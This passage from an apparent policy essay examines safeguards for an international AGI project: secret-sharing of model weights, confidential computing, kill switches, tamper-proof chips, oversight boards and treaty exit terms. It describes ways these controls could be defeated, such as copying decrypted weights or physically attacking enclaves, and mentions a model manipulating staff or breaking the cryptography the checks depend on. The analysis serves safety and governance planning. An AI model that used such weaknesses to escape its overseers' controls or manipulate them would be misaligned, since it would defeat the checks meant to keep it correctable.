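*f*(*x*) = *K* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵.

*K* is the key, and the other five numbers are random. The founders receive *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on up to *f*(9). Six points fix the curve and therefore *K*, but for every possible *K* there is a curve through any five points, so five founders learn nothing. (Real systems keep only the remainders after dividing by a large prime number, so that the size of a share gives no hint.)

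The United States would need five allies to unlock the model, and any four founders could block this. But 28 of the 84 possible groups of six founders exclude the United States, so its allies could unlock a copy without its consent, which American negotiators would presumably oppose.

The method protects well against theft. If a thief had a 10% chance of stealing each share, independently, the chance of getting at least six would be about 1 in 16,000. If each founder had a 10% chance of losing its share, the chance of losing at least four, which would lock the model for good, would be about 0.8%. A flaw in software that all nine used would invalidate both calculations.

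### Copying the weights while they are in use

The larger problem is that ordinary AI chips can't run an encrypted model. Once six founders have agreed to load it, the decrypted weights stay in the chips' memory until someone switches the machines off. The weights are even more exposed during training, because the chips change them continually for months, and a readable copy exists before there is a finished model to encrypt. A government that seized the building while the weights were readable would not need anyone's share of the key to copy them.

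Current chips offer partial protection, called confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that in Nvidia's version, the hardware encrypts data travelling between chips, keeps the data centre's own software from reading it, and produces a signed record of the software running. The founders could use that record to check from abroad that a site was running only software they had approved.

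However, this protection assumes that whoever houses the machines won't physically attack them. *C8s* (2026) describes one such system, states this assumption, and cites three recent attacks that used physical access to break similar protections. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the trend has been to give up resistance to physical attack to keep the machines fast. That trade-off may suit a bank that rents computers from Microsoft, but the founders would be defending the weights against the country where the computers are.

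Researchers disagree about whether the newest chips encrypt the weights in memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves its memory unprotected but its successor, the B100, encrypts it. *CloakLM* (2026) says that both generations control who may read the memory but store the weights there unencrypted. The founders should assume the worse case, since Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think states can probably defeat even the best secure enclosures now available.

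A better safeguard would be never to run the whole model in one country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a model whose weights are divided between two sites. One monitored data centre performs a small but crucial part of the calculation, such as a single layer of the network, and the other site does the rest. If the monitored site were outside the host country, the allies could stop the model at any time, and a host that seized the site on its own territory would have only part of the model. But sending every step of the calculation across a border would slow the model down. The host might also train a replacement for one missing layer much more cheaply than a whole model, so the foreign site would need to hold more than one layer.

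### Kill switches

If chips shut down only when they receive a "stop" signal, a host government can keep them running by cutting the cable that carries it. It would be safer to use chips that stop unless they regularly receive new permission, as in Bostrom's scheme of coded messages from several countries.

Remote shutdown conflicts with ordinary security. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes cutting the data centres off from outside networks to prevent theft, and accepts that this rules out remote shutdown, so the US president would have to give the shutdown order to a designated person inside. Couriers could instead carry signed permissions into an isolated building, though the host could take the couriers hostage.

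The host must also be unable to alter the chips. Petrie and Aarne describe a sealed enclosure with tamper sensors and a battery in case someone cuts the power. If the sensors detected an intrusion, the device would destroy its chip with a voltage surge, a small charge of burning material, or a permanent change to tiny connections in the circuit.

Nobody has yet built a tamper-resistant enclosure for frontier AI chips. In April 2025 only four devices had the highest American rating for tamper resistance, and they were security modules rather than AI chips. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the seal. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in protection would replace those without it in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. Protection added to existing chips would be quicker to introduce but easier to defeat.

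If a host seized a building and the switch worked, the host would be left with useless chips. But if it had already copied the weights, it could run them in other data centres, and American companies own many of those. The switch would therefore have to be in most of the advanced chips in the country, including those the project did not own.

MacAskill gives all the founders access to the switches but doesn't settle whether one founder could use them alone. If each founder could, and each had a 1% chance per year of doing so by mistake or because of a hacker, the risk of a false shutdown would be

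1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 8.6% a year.

Requiring four founders to agree would make accidents much rarer, but the United States could then prevent a shutdown by keeping five of its eight allies on its side.

In MacAskill's weaker alternative, each founder could destroy only its own chips. If the founders owned chips in proportion to their investments, the allies would have 15 ÷ 67 ≈ 22% of the total. Destroying them would be expensive and would still leave the United States with the other 78%.

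The project's AI might also learn to break the cryptography these checks rely on. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers used a model to find a much better attack on HAWK, a new method of signing digital messages, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. Shamir's method would survive such advances because it doesn't depend on a problem being hard to solve, but the encryption of the weights and the signatures on the permissions do. A project with the world's best AI might be the first to find a weakness in either.

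### Data centres in several countries

Like the 1946 plan to spread uranium plants, this arrangement would make a seizure obvious and leave the other members with resources of their own. If the United States took over its half of the computing power, the allies would still have the other half. To run the model on it, they would also need a copy of the model, six founders willing to unlock it, and engineers who could work without American help. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which considers how countries should prepare for losing access to foreign AI, concludes that having the weights is necessary but not sufficient for a national fallback.

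Belfield suggests transferring the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country, if security is good enough. This would give small members a real asset, but the project would have more sites to defend. If each of nine sites had an independent 5% chance of a theft, the chance of at least one theft would be 37%.

Spreading out the sites would still not reveal whether a host had secretly copied the weights, and a host that had done so could keep voting on the board.

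### Boards, auditors and a plan for a coup

Since the hardware can't yet do the job, the project would depend heavily on people with the authority to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes institutions for a project run by the US government alone, though an international one could use most of them:

| Safeguard | How it would work | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Board of technical experts | A supermajority must approve each major stage of training and use | A law giving it binding power, and members whom leaders can't easily remove |
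| Risk monitoring team | It estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage | A reliable way of estimating it, which nobody has |
| Internal audit | Specialists check whether the safety rules work and whether staff follow them | Full access, and people who understand both AI and auditing |
| Emergency pause | Any technical employee can have a training run stopped | Staff who aren't afraid to use it |
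| Plan for stolen weights | Officials negotiate with the thief's government | Noticing the theft |
| Plan for an internal coup | Others shut down the AI or send in the armed forces | Soldiers and officials who can still act without the AI |

The risk monitoring team would be separate from the people who manage the risks, because managers who want to continue have a reason to accept low estimates, as they did at NASA before the *Challenger* accident. The team would also forecast the risk several stages ahead.

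The emergency pause is probably the easiest to copy. An employee who saw something alarming would contact a designated colleague, who would halt the run. Extending the pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, and ultimately the board. The designated colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Toyota similarly lets any assembly worker stop the production line.

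The board's independence depends on how secure its members' jobs are. Hastings-Woodhouse models the board on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the inspectors general of federal agencies. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, and in June he dismissed a member of the commission. An international project could reduce this risk by having different governments appoint and pay its auditors, so that no single leader could remove them all.

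The plan for responding to a coup is the least developed. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions emergency shutdowns and military intervention, and leaves the wider problem of concentrated power to others. Both responses assume that the plotters are a faction inside the project. If the head of the host government were one of them, the army might be on their side.

### Two departures from nuclear treaties

A member that can't stop the project might want to leave it. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has an "extraordinary events" clause, like those in other arms-control treaties, that lets a country withdraw on three months' notice. According to Nielsen and Simpson (2004), the drafters took this clause from the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and added a requirement that the country also notify the UN Security Council and explain its reasons.

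North Korea used Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. It had given notice of withdrawal in 1993 but suspended that notice one day before it took effect, so in 2003 it said it needed to wait only one more day. It kept its reactor and the spent fuel, from which it could extract plutonium. Ford, writing in the Fletcher Forum, notes that the Security Council took no action until North Korea's first nuclear test, three years later.

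Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, argue that the right to leave the treaty is conditional. Under general treaty law, a country that leaves also remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member. But someone has to enforce any condition on leaving. In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to require buyers to return it if they ended their inspection agreements. A similar rule for AI could cover chips, but a country could return its model weights and secretly keep a copy.

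The threat of leaving can also be useful to a member. In September 2026, Iranian lawmakers were pushing a bill to leave the treaty, as John (2026) reports in *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*. By late November, the parliament was ready to pass such a bill quickly if the country's leaders decided to leave, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

Britain's departure from Euratom, the European nuclear community, was much calmer. Britain gave notice in March 2017, left in January 2020 and followed Euratom's rules until the end of that year. It used that time to set up its own inspection system and sign new agreements with the IAEA and its main nuclear suppliers. Euratom had formally owned the civilian nuclear material in Britain that could be used in bombs, and gave up that ownership when its rules stopped applying there.

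Britain could take so much with it because leaving Euratom gave it no dangerous new ability. It already had nuclear weapons and remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country that left an AGI project with the weights would be more like North Korea. Three months' notice, or even CERN's one to two years, would not help much if the country had copied the weights before announcing that it would leave.

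MacAskill's draft treaty doesn't mention withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members may leave such a treaty only if they meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and they must give a year's notice. Eight smaller countries would be unwise to rely on legal interpretation of those exceptions.

### What should a departing member keep?

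If a member leaves with the model weights and enough chips, it can start building its own AGI, which gives the others a reason to hurry. The legal right to leave has little practical value for a member that takes neither, especially if the treaty also bans large training runs by outsiders.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a simple model of when a country would break an agreement. It has two rival powers and sets the value of continued cooperation at 1. Winning a race is worth *W*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the race has a probability *d* of ending in catastrophe, and the country that breaks away first would otherwise win with probability *p*, it does better to stay when

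*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the country should stay unless its chance of winning is above 74%. If winning is worth 2, that threshold falls to 56%. Leaving with the model weights would raise the country's chance of winning, and leaving with nothing would lower it, so harsh exit terms make the agreement more stable.

But the model assumes that cooperation keeps its value. If the other members ignored a country's interests until staying was worth only 0.6 to it, the limit in the first example would fall from 74% to 44%. A project that relies on harsh exit terms therefore needs to treat its members well, even though those terms reduce the pressure on it to do so. The model also assumes two equal powers, such as the United States and China. A small country such as New Zealand would have almost no chance of winning a race, so the other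 members would not worry about its threat to leave.

The chips Aarne and Petrie propose would allow a compromise. A country could receive a copy of the model to run privately on its own chips, which would prevent the country from extracting the weights or removing the safeguards. The other members could not take the copy back. A country that left would keep a useful AI without getting everything it needed to build the next one. The copy would become outdated, though, and if it were good at AI research, it could still help the country start a rival project. The compromise also depends on tamper-proof chips that don't exist yet.

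An agreement could also be designed to make leaving slow. If all advanced chips enforced the agreed rules and no country could change the rules alone, a country that wanted to leave would first have to make chips without the controls. No country now has the whole supply chain for frontier chips, so the others would have time to respond. But one country might secretly find a way round the controls while its rivals' chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on checking compliance would probably be more stable, because the others could abandon the limits as soon as they detected cheating.

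### Expiry dates, new talks and outside research

Members could give the whole arrangement an end date instead of leaving one at a time, but those who benefit from the arrangement may later remove the date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so countries without nuclear weapons lost a future deadline at which they could have demanded more disarmament.

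A project with an end date also needs a rule for who gets the model. If MacAskill's project expired without one, the United States would keep half of the data centres and probably the company that had built the AI, so it might do better from expiry than from a new agreement. A fairer rule would end the project's permission to train larger models but keep the weights under shared control until the members had divided the assets.

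Chips could enforce such a deadline. In one of Aarne and Petrie's designs, each set of rules on the chips lasts for perhaps three months, and all the major powers must sign the next set. Without new rules the chips would lock, so any signatory could demand concessions by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the old rules, which removes that leverage, but a majority that liked the old rules could then keep them indefinitely. As a compromise, ordinary services could continue after the deadline while larger training runs stopped. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also proposes that controls on chips expire unless governments renew them. It would require several countries to agree before anyone could activate the controls, to prevent their use for censorship or repression.

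The same mechanism could force new talks. If six of the nine founders had to sign permanent terms before the chips would allow a larger training run, the United States would lose something by delaying, which it did not under Intelsat. MacAskill's proposed one-month convention also sets a time for talks, but it relies on an American promise to stop.

Permitting research outside the project, as MacAskill's narrower monopoly would, would preserve outside critics and give unhappy members and employees somewhere to go without breaking the treaty. Hastings-Woodhouse would put research on verifying AI treaties outside the core project, where security could be looser and foreign scientists could take part. American and Soviet scientists worked together on a similar problem in 1988, testing ways to measure each other's underground nuclear explosions.

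Using outside laboratories as a check raises part of the same dilemma as exit. Laboratories close behind the project would limit how long it could pause, while those many years behind would be poor judges of its newest model. The project could give the latter supervised access to that model without the weights, so that they could look for faults but still be far from able to build a rival. This would work as long as the project did not decide which laboratories got access or what they could publish.
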